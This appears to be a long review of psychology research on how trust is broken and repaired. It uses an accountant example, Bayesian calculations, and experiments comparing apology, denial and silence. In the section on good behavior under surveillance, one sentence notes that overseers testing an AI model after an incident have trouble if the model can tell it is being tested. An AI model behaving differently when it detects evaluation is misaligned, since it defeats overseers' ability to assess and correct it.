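Participants' use of the other relationship feature, the probability of another violation, is harder to defend. Tomlinson and colleagues found that they gave it less weight when the original violation was large. Fulmer reads this as a sign that people had already made up their minds and stayed unwilling to reconcile even when a repeat was improbable. This seems to go against the manufacturer's own interests. The chance of another late delivery should matter more to her if the first one shut down her factory than if it delayed her work by an afternoon.

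### What later good behavior can do

If early breaches leave such lasting impressions, victims might dismiss later good behavior. Maliqi, Lalot and Quiamzade (2025), in *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology*, tested a similar idea with 204 employees in Switzerland. The employees watched a staged interview in which a job candidate was accused of making a serious mistake in an earlier job. She apologized in one version and denied the mistake in the other. The apology made the better first impression, as in other research on competence violations. The employees then received good news about her.

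The news helped the candidate by about the same amount in both versions, although the researchers had expected people to give it more weight when it matched what they already thought. This suggests that people will still take in evidence in favor of someone who starts badly. But if the same good behavior raises everyone's score equally, it won't close the gap between her and someone who started well.

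This would explain why participants came to think better of the partners who defected immediately in the prisoner's dilemma, but those partners didn't catch up. The parallel isn't exact, since the Swiss employees received one piece of news and the students watched 30 rounds of good behavior. The first impression in the Swiss experiment also depended partly on how the candidate answered the accusation, and not only on the original mistake, which was the same in both versions.

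Her answer also affected what employees expected of their own team if she joined it. When she apologized, they expected more collaboration and better performance. One person's response to an old mistake can change what people expect of a whole group, including members who had no part in the mistake.

In established relationships, people may be able to act before a disturbance becomes a breach. *Plain Sailing or Choppy Water?* draws on interviews with both members of 26 pairs of managers and employees about events that had unsettled their relationship, such as a change in one person's role or the sale of the company. The pairs first tried to work out what the event meant, then dealt with it by reaching a shared understanding, reassuring each other and solving the problem together. Some ended up trusting each other more than before, which the paper attributes partly to what they had learned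 about each other under pressure.

This suggests that a long relationship can soften a breach more actively, by giving people ways to contain the damage. But the study covered pairs who trusted each other. Pairs whose trust had collapsed after a similar event were probably missing from it, so it can't show how often a long relationship protects people.

A good history also offers only limited protection. The managers in *Why don't I trust you now?* tolerated at most two violations before their trust fell significantly. More forgiving managers lost less trust, and so did younger and less experienced ones. That last result is a little surprising if experience is supposed to teach people that everyone makes mistakes sometimes.

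### Three variables, none of them a stage

These studies vary or measure at least three things that can vary independently, so their findings can't be treated as tests of the stage model. The studies don't support equating early rounds with calculus-based trust and late rounds with something deeper.

Duration is how much experience the trustor has had of the trustee before the breach. After ten cooperative rounds of a game, a student may be able to predict her partner's next move, but we can't tell from those rounds whether she thinks he is a decent person or only that he likes the payoffs. Two people can do business for twenty years and still trust each other only because each calculates that the other gains by cooperating.

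Initial trust is how much someone expects from another party before their relationship has had time to develop. The managers in Robinson's study trusted their employers when they had barely started work, so their trust can't have come from a long relationship.

Shared identity can exist without either of the others, as between strangers who went to the same university. Shared identity alone isn't identification-based trust, which also requires shared aims. Commitment to an institution, which Brockner studied, is closer to that kind of trust, but employees who care about their company don't necessarily believe that it shares their aims.

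To test the stage model, researchers would have to find out what each trustor was relying on before the breach, then check whether the breach's effects varied with it. Showing that late breaches do more harm than early ones would not be enough, because higher expectations, a larger investment or surprise could also explain the difference.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies both the stage of the relationship and the type of violation. The laboratory games are poorly suited to comparing types of violation, because a partner in a prisoner's dilemma chooses to defect. Participants will usually take that as a sign of his motives, not his ability, although some may think he hasn't understood the game. When Lount and colleagues asked for words to describe the partner, the unkind answers included "greedy and stupid," which refers to both motives and ability. Their findings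 on timing may therefore apply to selfish acts but not to honest mistakes.

*Why don't I trust you now?* comes closest to filling the gap. It examined whether the trustee was unwilling or unable to do what the trustor expected, and how often the trustee had let the trustor down before. But the number of earlier violations doesn't measure how close a relationship is, since a close friend may have let someone down more often than a stranger has.

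A proper test could use the accountant from the tax-return example. Some clients would trust her because she had a contract to lose, others because they had long known how she worked, and others because they shared her values. In each group, half would learn that she had misread a rule and half that she had filed a false figure on purpose, with the same penalty in both cases. Researchers would measure trust before the breach, just after it and some months later.

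If the stage model is right, a false figure should damage trust most among clients who thought she shared their values. A misread rule might hardly trouble those clients, but it could worry the ones who thought they knew how carefully she worked. Deliberate deceit might also ruin trust in all three groups, in which case the stage would matter only for mistakes.

The gap may exist partly because researchers can't assign people to a ten-year friendship the way they assign students to a round of a game, and they shouldn't ask one friend to deceive another. Instead, they would have to ask people in real relationships to imagine a breach, or follow many of them and wait for breaches to happen.

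## Why does one dishonest act count for more than one mistake?

Suppose an accountant's faulty return costs a client $2,000 in penalties. He may well let her file next year's return if she misread a rule, but he will probably look for someone else if she entered a false figure on purpose, even though he lost the same amount. To explain differences like this, the psychologists Reeder and Brewer argued in 1979 that people make different assumptions about how ability and honesty limit what a person does, and that these assumptions determine how much they infer from a single act.

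### Ceilings and floors

Reeder and Brewer's account is a schematic model of how people attribute dispositions, which are lasting tendencies to act in a certain way. A schema, in this sense, is a set of assumptions about which acts go with which dispositions. Kim and colleagues describe the reasoning about ability roughly as follows:

1. People assume that someone with great ability can perform well or badly, depending on the task and on how hard she tries.
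2. They assume that someone with little ability can only perform badly.
3. A poor performance could therefore come from either person, so it reveals little.
4. An excellent performance could come only from the able one, so it reveals a lot.

People make the opposite assumptions about honesty. They expect an honest person to behave honestly in every situation, and a dishonest person to behave well or badly depending on what she stands to gain and whether she can get away with it. They therefore assume that only a dishonest person would commit a dishonest act, though either could act honestly.

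People tend to judge ability by someone's best performance and honesty by her worst act. Kim and colleagues point out that someone who hits one home run is seen as a home run hitter even if she strikes out afterwards, while someone who embezzles once is still seen as an embezzler even if she steals nothing more for years.

*You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* (Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments in which Reeder and colleagues later tested these assumptions. Participants doubted that a very unintelligent person could pass for a highly intelligent one, but found the reverse easier to imagine. They also thought a very dishonest person was more likely to try to act very honestly for a reward than a very honest person was to try to act very dishonestly for one. The question about intelligence concerned what people can do, while the question about honesty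 concerned what they will try to do. An honest accountant can type a false figure as easily as a dishonest one, but people call her honest because they expect her not to.

### A lie and a mistake in numbers

Diagnosticity is how strongly an act distinguishes one kind of person from another. The likelihood ratio measures it, which is the probability of the act if the person is of the first kind divided by its probability if she is of the second. A ratio of 1 means that the act is no evidence either way. By Bayes' rule, a trustor's odds that she is of the first kind should equal his odds before the act multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

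Suppose a client is 90 per cent sure that his accountant is honest, which is odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that an honest accountant would file a deliberately false return 1 per cent of the time, and a dishonest one 20 per cent of the time. (All these probabilities are invented.) If she files one, the odds that she is honest fall to 9 to 20, because a dishonest accountant is 20 times as likely to do so. The client should now be 31 per cent sure that she is honest (9/29).

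Suppose a competent accountant makes a certain error 10 per cent of the time and an incompetent one makes it 40 per cent of the time, which is only four times as often. If he is also 90 per cent sure that she is competent and she then makes the error, the odds that she is competent fall to 9 to 4, so he should still be 69 per cent sure of it.

The gap widens when she does something good. Suppose that after the error she succeeds at a hard task, which a competent accountant manages 60 per cent of the time and an incompetent one 5 per cent. The ratio is 12 in her favor, and the client's belief in her competence rises to 96 per cent, higher than before the error. If she lied and then files an honest return, the ratio is only about 1.24, because honest accountants file honest returns 99 per cent of the time and dishonest ones 80 per cent. His belief in her honesty rises only to 36 per cent, and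 she would need about 15 honest returns to bring it back to 90 per cent.

This comparison is a little unfair because it sets a hard test of competence against an easy test of honesty. The table adds an easy test of competence and a hard test of honesty, in which she turns down a chance to cheat even though she thinks nobody would ever find out.

| What she does after the breach | Probability if she is honest (or competent) | Probability if she isn't | Client's belief after one such act | Acts needed to get back to 90% |
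|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a lie: files an ordinary honest return | 0.99 | 0.80 | 36% | 15 |
| After a lie: turns down a safe chance to cheat | 0.95 | 0.20 | 68% | 2 |
| After an error: files an ordinary correct return | 0.90 | 0.60 | 77% | 4 |
| After an error: succeeds at a hard task | 0.60 | 0.05 | 96% | 1 |

Trust in competence still recovers faster in both pairs, partly because it fell less. But passing two hard tests of honesty restores more trust than passing a dozen easy ones.

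The size of the fall depends heavily on how rarely honest people lie. If an honest accountant would file a false return 5 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent, the client should still be 69 per cent sure of her honesty after she files one, the same as his confidence in her competence after the error. If he instead believes that honest people never cheat, which is how Kim and colleagues state the assumption, one proven lie takes his belief in her honesty to zero. No amount of later good conduct can raise it, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. If he later starts to trust her again, he must have thought that honest people sometimes lie or that she might not have lied, or he must now think she has changed.

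### What caused it?

So far the client has known whether the false figure was deliberate. Usually he has to work that out. Tomlinson and Mayer (2009), in *The Role of Causal Attribution Dimensions in Trust Repair*, argue that three features of the cause matter, which they take from Bernard Weiner's version of attribution theory.

The first is locus, meaning whether the cause lies in the trustee or outside her. If the tax software dropped a digit, the wrong figure is hardly evidence about the accountant. The second, controllability, is whether she could have prevented the mistake. She couldn't have known about a rule that changed overnight, but she could have checked her sums. The third, stability, is whether the cause will last. An accountant who has never learned one rule can learn it in an afternoon, but one who is hopeless with figures will still be making mistakes next year.

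In the example, an external cause moves the likelihood ratio towards 1, because the software would have dropped the digit whoever was using it. Control helps the client decide which belief to revise. He will doubt her skill if she did her best and failed, and her standards if she could have done better and didn't bother. Stability also matters, because he may be sure why she did it and still need to know whether she will do it again.

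A deliberate lie comes from the liar and was usually within her control, so the main point left to dispute is whether its cause is stable, meaning likely to recur. The schematic model implies that people will assume it is. Two experiments in *A cognitive process model of trust repair* (Tomlinson, Nelson and Langlinais, 2020) support the idea that an offender's efforts to make amends work partly by making the cause seem less likely to recur, so that the victim sees the offender as fairer and trusts her more.

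The three features can support different conclusions. Suppose the accountant's employer threatened to fire her unless she entered the false figure. The threat came from outside and ended when she changed jobs, but she could have refused. The client may decide that the cause is gone, but he has also learned that she gives in to that kind of threat, and she may still have that weakness at the new firm.

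### Small lapses and gross errors

People seem to think that honest people can have small lapses. Rusconi and colleagues ran four studies of ordinary traits and behavior, with a total of 409 participants. Participants thought a fair person was more likely to behave unfairly than an unfair person was to behave fairly. For instance, they could more easily imagine a sincere person covering for somebody than an insincere person telling the truth. The pattern was about as strong for competence.

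That is close to the opposite of what the schematic model suggests about honesty. The two may be compatible, since much of the earlier research used extreme cases and the questions differed. Rusconi and colleagues asked how often people behave in a certain way, whereas Reeder's question about honesty was what people would try to do for a reward. Rusconi and colleagues think self-protection explains their result, because it is safer to expect the occasional lapse from a good person than to count on decency from a bad one.

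By Bayes' rule, these expectations imply that a good act should count for slightly more than a bad one. Suppose someone thinks that fair people act unfairly 30 per cent of the time and unfair people act fairly 20 per cent of the time (invented numbers again). An unfair act is then 2.7 times as likely to come from an unfair person as from a fair one, but a fair act is 3.5 times as likely to come from a fair person. Rusconi and colleagues suspect that people would still give an immoral act heavy weight when they saw one, which would mean that their judgments don't simply follow from their expectations.

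The seriousness of the act also matters when people judge a particular person. Rusconi and colleagues describe experiments by Wojciszke and his co-workers in which participants read about two good and two bad things that someone had done. When all four acts were extreme, the bad ones, such as causing an accident and running away, outweighed the good ones. When all four were mild, the bad ones, such as pushing to the front of a queue, had no extra weight. An accountant who tells a client that his return is "nearly done" before she has opened the file has lied to him, but few people would consider this as serious as putting a false figure on the return.

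The assumption that able people may fail at anything is also wrong for gross errors, which they rarely make. A bad day doesn't explain why an accountant doesn't know that clients can owe tax on capital gains. Suppose a competent accountant would make that mistake once in a thousand returns and an incompetent one once in ten. The mistake is then 100 times as likely to come from an incompetent accountant on any given return, so a client who was 90 per cent sure of the accountant's competence should now be about 8 per cent sure. This lowers trust more than the lie in the worked example did, so a lie isn't always stronger evidence about a person than a mistake is.

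People may also state the rule about honesty more strictly than they apply it. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies with 3,545 participants on why hypocrisy is so common. It explores the possibility that someone who admits to a flexible view of lying can be judged more harshly than a hypocrite who condemns all lying. If so, a client who declares that no honest person ever lies may be giving the respectable answer, and his private estimate of how often honest people lie could be well above zero.

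Even people with unusually strong scruples sometimes act dishonestly. People who score high on Honesty-Humility, a personality trait, avoid manipulating others for gain and feel little temptation to break rules. In *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness*, such people sometimes misreported a result so that they and another player would get equal amounts. The finding is preliminary because it didn't fully repeat across the three studies, but it gives one reason to ask whom a lie was meant to benefit before treating it as evidence of bad character.

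### Good behavior when cheating doesn't pay

The other half of the assumption, that dishonest people often behave well, has better support. In *Cognitive control in honesty and dishonesty under different conflict scenarios*, 95 students at a Chinese university did a task that gave them chances to cheat. All of them were honest when honesty and self-interest didn't conflict. When the two clearly conflicted, 52 students cheated, about 30 times each on average. An honest answer in the trials without conflict was equally likely from those who cheated later and those who never did (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it couldn't help an observer tell them apart.

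Small sums can greatly change how often people tell the truth. *Prefrontal connections express individual differences in intrinsic resistance* reports an experiment in which participants chose between lying and telling the truth, with the amount of money that honesty cost them varying between trials. They told the truth 87 per cent of the time when it cost them nothing, 50 per cent when it cost one Swiss franc, and 14 per cent when it cost four. Some participants told the truth on every trial, and others on fewer than one in ten.

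Given figures like these, the client's 90 per cent confidence that a stranger is honest also looks far too high if "honest" means never cheating when it pays. His estimate is more reasonable if he means only that she won't file false returns, since many people who would lie to an experimenter for four francs would presumably not commit tax fraud.

Good behavior under surveillance, like good behavior without temptation, is weak evidence of honesty. An accountant who knows a partner will review every return has good reason to file honest ones whatever her principles, so the partner learns little from a year of clean returns about what she would do without the review. Overseers who test an AI model after an incident have a similar difficulty if the model can tell it is being tested.

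The informative case is the second row of the table, where she could cheat safely and doesn't. But the client usually never hears about such a chance. He may occasionally find out, for example if she points out that he has overpaid her. Even then, she may have guessed that he would notice.

### How consistent is honesty?

This assumes that honesty is a lasting tendency. If the situation alone determined whether people lied, a false return would reveal the pressures on the accountant that week but nothing about her character. Psychologists have long suspected that dishonesty depends largely on the situation, because earlier research found little consistency in dishonest behavior. The Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?* explains that those studies had compared very different situations.

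Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2025, *Cheat, cheat, repeat*) gave 1,916 people up to three similar chances to cheat, as much as three years apart. They varied the task, the size of the reward and whether it was money or an escape from tedious work. The tasks included a coin toss, a lottery and a "mind game."

In tasks like these, nobody can prove that a particular person lied. If 100 people toss a coin in private and 75 report the winning side, about 25 of the roughly 50 who lost must have lied. Thielmann and colleagues therefore developed a statistical model to estimate the extent to which the same people cheated each time, and found strong consistency in most comparisons.

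This is good evidence that a lie predicts further lies in similar situations, but weaker evidence that honest acts reveal nothing. Because lying in these tasks was profitable and safe, honest acts were informative too. If behavior was consistent, someone who told the truth the first time was also likely to tell it the next time.

In a smaller study, *How often do you cheat?* (Leisge, Kaczmarek and Schaefer, 2024), 63 students reported their own scores for money in a picture puzzle, a throwing task and a test of strength. The researchers compared each student's reports with their actual scores and found that each student's level of dishonesty stayed relatively stable across the three tasks, which supports the same conclusion.

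Leisge and colleagues also warn that an honest mistake can look like cheating. In an older test that relies on arithmetic, participants may miscalculate and sincerely believe that they have solved a puzzle with no solution. Similarly, if careless but honest accountants sometimes file figures that look like deliberate fraud, such a figure gives the client weaker evidence of dishonesty than the worked example implies.

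Whether someone cheats also depends on how character and circumstances combine. Earlier studies had found that people high in Honesty-Humility cheat less, and *Who lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) followed them with a reanalysis of 16 studies. In an experiment with 114 people, Markowitz (2021) varied whether the situation encouraged cheating and found that both personality and situation predicted who cheated. Personality mattered more in some situations than in others, and data from another 5,757 people supported this. A false tax return is therefore better evidence of what the accountant will do on her next return, under similar pressure, than of whether she would hand in a lost wallet.

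The calculation in the worked example also holds only if the 15 honest returns are independent of one another, which real acts seldom are. In six experiments, Reeck (2025, *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default*) found that repeated cheating can turn into continuous cheating, especially when conditions change gradually. If lies come in runs, a second lie soon after the first may show that a habit is forming. Honest acts can also come in runs, for reasons that have little to do with character. If the same partner was watching closely each time, 15 honest returns may be hardly better evidence of honesty than one.

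## When does an apology repair more trust than a denial?

Someone who apologizes admits that she did what others accuse her of, but also promises not to do it again. A denial leaves open the possibility that she is innocent, but gives the trustor no reason to expect any change. Which of the two restores more trust depends on how much trust she loses by admitting guilt and how much she regains by promising to change.

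Earlier experiments had supported both apology and denial. Kim and colleagues cite one in which victims thought better of someone who had hurt them, and retaliated less, if that person apologized. In another, by Sigal and co-workers, people watched a staged debate in which one political candidate accused the other of sexual or financial misconduct. The accused candidate won more votes and seemed more honest after denying the accusation than after apologizing.

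Kim and colleagues thought that the type of violation might explain the conflict. People usually hold one mistake against someone less than one lie, so an accused person who admits a mistake should lose little trust, and her promise to do better should win back a lot. If she admits deceit, she should lose more trust than any promise can win back.

### The job interview

To test this, Kim and colleagues showed 200 students, most of them on graduate business courses, a filmed interview with a job candidate called Ballou. Each student played a manager who needed a senior tax accountant. The recruiter in the film has heard from people at Ballou's old firm that she filed an incorrect tax return. In half of the films they say she did it out of ignorance, and in the other half on purpose. The recruiter has no proof of either.

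Ballou then either apologizes and promises it won't happen again, or denies the accusation and blames office politics. The rest of the footage is the same in all four versions, so differences in the ratings should come from the accusation and Ballou's response.

The students rated Ballou's competence and integrity on seven-point scales. They also rated their general willingness to take risks on her, how likely they were to hire her, and how much responsibility they would give her if they did. In a pilot study, another 71 students rated her just before and just after the accusation, without hearing her answer.

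| When students rated her | Integrity, accused of a mistake | Hiring, accused of a mistake | Integrity, accused of deceit | Hiring, accused of deceit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the accusation (pilot) | 5.32 | 5.28 | 5.11 | 4.84 |
| Just after the accusation (pilot) | 3.51 | 3.26 | 2.14 | 2.00 |
| After an apology | 5.32 | 4.56 | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| After a denial | 4.27 | 4.22 | 4.39 | 4.45 |

The apology did better than the denial when the accusation was of a mistake, but worse when it was of deceit. The standardized coefficients for this interaction were .44 for perceived integrity, .20 for hiring and .14 for job responsibilities. Given how the researchers coded the conditions, apologizing for a mistake and denying deceit scored higher than the other two combinations by twice each coefficient. The gap was .88 standard deviations for integrity (a large difference), .40 for hiring and .28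 for responsibilities. The researchers found no reliable interaction for perceived competence or general willingness to take risks.

Ballou's integrity score was about the same whether she denied a mistake or deceit. Most of the difference came from the apology, after which her score was nearly twice as high for a mistake as for deceit. So the students thought much less of someone who admitted to deceit, but they don't seem to have found a denial of it especially convincing.

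The evidence that apologies work better for mistakes is weaker than the main result suggests. Students who heard about a mistake gave Ballou the same responsibilities after an apology as after a denial (3.04 for both), and were only slightly more likely to hire her after an apology. The apology clearly improved how they saw her integrity, but not her competence (scores of 4.56 and 4.46).

That doesn't quite fit the theory, in which the apology should help because people expect her to perform better in future. The students may simply have liked that she owned up. Consistent with this, perceived integrity statistically accounted for the interaction's effects on both hiring and responsibilities, while perceived competence didn't.

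In most cases, an apology or denial restored only part of the lost trust. In the pilot, the likelihood of hiring the candidate fell by 2.84 points after an accusation of deceit. Compared with that low point, the likelihood was 2.45 points higher among students who heard a denial and 1.57 points higher among those who heard an apology. The exception was the integrity score after an apology for a mistake, which matched the pilot's starting level exactly.

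These comparisons are rough because the pilot used different students and its film stopped right after the accusation. Kim and colleagues suspect that viewers wondered what else they were about to hear. Some of the apparent recovery might have happened whatever Ballou answered.

### When the truth comes out

In the first experiment, participants never learned whether Ballou was guilty. In the second, Kim and colleagues showed the same interviews to 444 students and then gave them a memo with a ruling from the State Board of Public Accountancy. Half of the students read that an audit had cleared her, and the other half read that it had found evidence of malfeasance but that the Board had let her keep her license.

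| Accusation and ruling | Integrity after apology | Integrity after denial | Hiring after apology | Hiring after denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake, guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Mistake, innocent | 5.34 | 5.07 | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Deceit, guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Deceit, innocent | 3.39 | 5.30 | 4.38 | 5.67 |

The earlier pattern persisted on every measure except perceived competence, with coefficients of .32 for perceived integrity, .19 for willingness to take risks, .10 for hiring and .09 for responsibilities. Kim and colleagues argue that an apology or a denial must do more than indicate guilt, since the students now had a ruling on that. They think the students still gave weight to the apology's promise of reform. Trust was also lower on all five measures when the ruling contradicted Ballou's answer.

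In every row of the table, once the students knew the truth, the truthful answer scored higher than the false one, or nearly as high. For mistakes, the apology's advantage came almost entirely from the candidates whom the Board found guilty. For deceit, the denial's advantage on integrity came entirely from the candidates the Board cleared. So it would be wrong to conclude that a person who cheated can protect her reputation by denying it even after an investigation proves she did.

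Being caught in a false denial was very damaging when the original offense was minor, because the lie turned a competence violation into an integrity violation. A candidate who had made a mistake and lied about it scored 2.62 on integrity, no better than one who admitted filing a false return on purpose.

False confessions could also be damaging. A candidate who apologized for deceit and then turned out to be innocent scored 3.39 on integrity, well below one who admitted a real mistake. Students may have seen her confession as another lie, since the memo gave them no other explanation for it, such as fear or a wish to protect a colleague.

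The ruling used the word "malfeasance" for both accusations. Because malfeasance usually means deliberate wrongdoing, some students in the mistake condition may have concluded that the Board had found something worse than a mistake. About a quarter of participants also incorrectly answered at least one of the four questions about the accusation, reply and ruling.

### Does it pay to lie?

Kim and colleagues worry that their results give guilty people a reason to lie. Among candidates whom the Board found guilty of deceit, those who had falsely denied it and those who had confessed received similar scores for integrity, willingness to take risks (3.05 for those who lied and 2.90 for those who confessed) and responsibilities (2.98 and 3.15). Kim and colleagues call it irrational to penalize a false denial so little.

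But the liars scored lower on the other two measures. Their competence score was 5.11, against 5.78 for those who confessed, and their hiring score was 1.25 points lower, which is a serious loss for a job applicant.

Whether lying helps a guilty person depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose Ballou filed the false return on purpose and cares only about being hired. If nobody ever investigates, the first experiment suggests that denying it raises her hiring score by 0.88 points compared with apologizing. If the Board finds her guilty, the second suggests that denying it lowers her score by 1.25 points. Denial therefore gives her a higher expected score than an apology if the chance of a ruling against her is below about 41 per cent (0.88 / (0.88 + 1.25)).

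If she cares more about looking honest than about getting the job, she has even less reason to confess. Compared with an apology, a denial raises her integrity rating by 1.66 points if nobody investigates and doesn't lower it if the Board finds her guilty. She has no such reason to deny a mistake, because the apology scored higher on both integrity and hiring, with or without a ruling of guilt.

The 41 per cent figure combines average scores from two groups of students, so it is only a rough guide. It also doesn't account for her conscience or any legal consequences of confessing. But references often pass on accusations that no board will examine, and in those cases a guilty candidate may be fairly confident that the truth won't come out.

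An innocent candidate may instead be tempted to apologize when others accuse her of a mistake. Apologizing does her almost no harm, even if the Board later clears her, and it may save her an argument. An employer who hears a quick apology for a small error therefore can't be sure that the candidate made the error.

### Blaming circumstances, or saying nothing

In the films, Ballou's apology accepts all the blame, but she might have apologized and added that the client gave her the wrong figures. The same four researchers compared these two kinds of apology in *When More Blame Is Better Than Less* (2006). As its title suggests, accepting more of the blame can be the better choice. In *Repairing Trust with Individuals vs. Groups*, Kim, Cooper and colleagues (2012) count the 2006 paper among the studies in which the effect of an answer depended on the type of violation.

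According to the theory behind the interview experiments, an apology for a mistake should work better if the person accepts full blame, because guilt does little harm in that case and someone who takes responsibility seems more likely to improve. After deceit, it should work better to blame circumstances, such as pressure from a boss, because the admission is then weaker evidence of bad character.

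She might also refuse to confirm or deny the accusation. Lawyers often advise this, and it can have an honest purpose, such as protecting a colleague or a client's privacy. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) compares this response, which it calls reticence, with apologies and denials.

There are two predictions about how well silence repairs trust. The first is that if people weigh only what an answer reveals about guilt and reform, silence should fall between confession and denial. After an accusation of deceit, for example, it should repair more trust than a confession but less than a denial.

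The other prediction is that silence will do as badly as whichever of apology or denial does worse. It comes from research by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert on how people come to believe claims. Descartes thought that people first understand a claim and then decide whether to believe it, while Spinoza thought that they believe it as soon as they understand it and need further effort to reject it. Gilbert's experiments supported Spinoza. If Spinoza was right, people who hear an accusation begin by believing it, and silence gives them no reason to stop.

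In the first experiment, 102 graduate business students watched the Ballou interview. The results repeated the original pattern, with silence falling between denial and apology on perceived integrity. When the accusation was of deceit, Ballou scored 4.41 after a denial, 3.57 after refusing to comment and 2.22 after an apology. The hiring scores fit Spinoza's view better, because silence (3.29) scored only slightly higher than the apology (3.06) and clearly lower than the denial (4.29).

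A separate pilot with 36 students raises doubts about whether an apology for deceit repairs trust. Students who heard the accusation of deceit but no answer rated Ballou 2.93 for integrity and 3.53 for hiring, both higher than her scores after apologizing. In the 2004 experiment, her scores had been higher with the apology than with no answer. Only 15 of the pilot students heard about deceit, so the difference could be chance, but confessing to deceit may leave an accused person worse off than the accusation alone.

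In their second experiment, Ferrin and colleagues showed 241 undergraduates in Singapore staged news reports about Jack Whitfield, the head of a struggling technology company. Whitfield asks his employees to take a 10 per cent pay cut and promises to give up preferred stock worth about 10 per cent of his own pay. They agree, partly because of his promise. A month later, a newspaper reports that he received the stock anyway because his contract didn't allow the company to take it back. Either he knew this when he made the promise, or he hadn't read his contract carefully enough to know.

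An apology worked best when Whitfield hadn't known. He scored 4.70 for integrity after apologizing, 3.99 after denying that he had received the stock and 3.60 after refusing to comment. When he had known, he scored low whatever he said: 2.27 after apologizing, 2.81 after denying and 2.49 after refusing to comment. The difference between denying and apologizing in that case was much smaller than in the interview experiments, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.00 to 1.09.

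Denials may have helped Whitfield less because he had to deny receiving a payment, which someone could presumably check. In this case, willingness to take risks on him was also almost the same after silence and after a denial (2.82 and 2.83). The general warning against silence therefore has better support for mistakes, where an apology clearly beat silence in this experiment, than for deceit.

Many of the students did not object to Whitfield's silence itself. On average, the students rated it slightly more legitimate than "not sure". But they didn't withhold judgment about him, even though he had asked them to.

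### Decisions by committee

Hiring decisions and investigations often involve several people, so results for individuals may not apply to groups. Kim, Cooper and colleagues had 673 undergraduates watch the Ballou interview and rate her both alone and, after five minutes of discussion, in groups of three to six. Half of the students gave their individual ratings first. The analysis included 142 groups that had correctly understood the accusation and the answer.

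Groups trusted her less than individuals did, rating her 3.87 for integrity, compared with 4.42, and 4.13 for hiring, compared with 4.78. Groups were harsher when she apologized for deceit or denied a mistake, the responses that also worked worse with individuals. When she denied deceit or apologized for a mistake, groups and individuals didn't differ significantly, although the researchers had expected groups to be more generous.

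The arguments people heard during the discussion seem to have been the cause. The balance of arguments for and against Ballou helped explain the groups' ratings of her integrity and their hiring decisions, while members' felt pressure to agree did not. Members may have heard reasons for doubt that they hadn't thought of themselves.

After a group discussion, people kept their new opinions at least until they judged her alone again. They then gave her 3.86 for integrity, while people judging her alone for the first time gave her 4.39. An individual's earlier opinion had little effect on the group's verdict. A manager who wants to know what each colleague thinks of a candidate should probably ask before the meeting.

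It isn't clear that the groups judged Ballou more accurately, because the film doesn't reveal whether she was guilty. They may have been more careful, or they may have talked one another into unfair suspicion. For the accused, though, confessing deceit to a panel looks even less attractive than confessing it to one manager.

### A bribe on camera

The experiments described so far come from the same group of researchers. In *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (2017), a different team, Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, tested whether denial would still have an advantage when the accused was a company and the evidence against it was good.

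In their experiment, 282 students at Lund University in Sweden read newspaper articles about Renergi, a fictional Swedish energy company whose executives allegedly bribed foreign officials to win contracts. In the weak-evidence version, the officials deny taking money and the investigation is ongoing. In the strong-evidence version, hidden-camera footage shows an Indian official accepting a bribe from a Renergi executive. The company then either admits the bribery and apologizes or calls the accusations groundless.

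| Evidence and company's answer | Ability | Benevolence | Integrity | Trusting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, apology | 3.19 | 2.91 | 2.44 | 2.42 |
| Weak, denial | 4.06 | 3.22 | 3.59 | 3.14 |
| Strong, apology | 3.71 | 2.79 | 2.43 | 2.46 |
| Strong, denial | 3.70 | 3.11 | 3.16 | 2.61 |

Fuoli and colleagues found that denial worked better than an apology when the evidence was weak, as they had expected. Contrary to their expectations, an apology did not work better when the evidence was strong. Denial still produced higher ratings of integrity, while the two responses did about equally well on ability and trusting intentions. The researchers also report that denial did better on benevolence, but their full statistical model explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in those scores.

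The footage weakened the denial but hardly changed the company's integrity score when it apologized, presumably because its admission was enough to convince readers that it had paid the bribe.

Despite the paper's title, the students weren't sure that the company was guilty. They rated the strength of the evidence at 4.84 out of 7, and an official might have had an innocent explanation for taking money. Fuoli and colleagues speculate that Renergi's firm denial may also have been easier to believe in Sweden, where corruption is rare and people trust the courts.

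The result is therefore more consistent with the effect of the ruling in the Ballou experiment than it first appears. A denial can still work against strong evidence as long as people can imagine that it is true. Ballou's denial lost its advantage when a board with authority over the profession found Ballou guilty.

Earlier experiments on how companies should respond to a crisis had mostly favored apologies. Fuoli and colleagues point out that many of these experiments were about accidents or faulty products, which people may blame on incompetence. An airline also can't plausibly deny that one of its planes has crashed. Some experiments combined the apology with something else, such as a promise to pay customers' medical bills, so it is impossible to tell how much of the benefit came from the apology.

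The Swedish students gave their ratings soon after reading the articles. Fuoli and colleagues cite a long case study by Gillespie and co-workers, which concluded that openness helps an organization in the long run even if it hurts at first. One company's history can't establish that, but the experiments in which denial repaired more trust can't rule it out, because they lasted only about twenty minutes.

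### How far do the findings reach?

The basic pattern has held up well in the experiments that tested it. After an accusation of deceit, people who denied it were rated higher on integrity than people who apologized, by 1.66 points in the first Ballou experiment, 2.19 in the first experiment by Ferrin and colleagues, and 0.54 in Singapore. In the Swedish experiment, the difference was 1.15 points when the evidence was weak and 0.73 when it was strong. These differences vary so much that an accused person couldn't predict how much a denial would help her.

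The evidence is also narrow. Four of the six experiments used the same story about a tax accountant, the only independent test didn't include a competence violation, and all the participants were students. The answers also explained much less of the variation in decisions than in opinions. In the first Ballou experiment, the type of accusation and her answer together explained 37 per cent of the variation in perceived integrity but only 6 per cent of the variation in hiring.

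The participants had lost nothing themselves and were judging a stranger over something she had allegedly done to somebody else. The client who paid the penalty for the false return might want an apology more than an employer would, because he wants her to admit that she wronged him. He might also be less willing to accept a denial if he has seen the paperwork.

Kim and colleagues expect the pattern to hold in longer relationships, but didn't test this. The results of Bottom and colleagues suggest that a longer history might change which response works best, even for the same type of violation.

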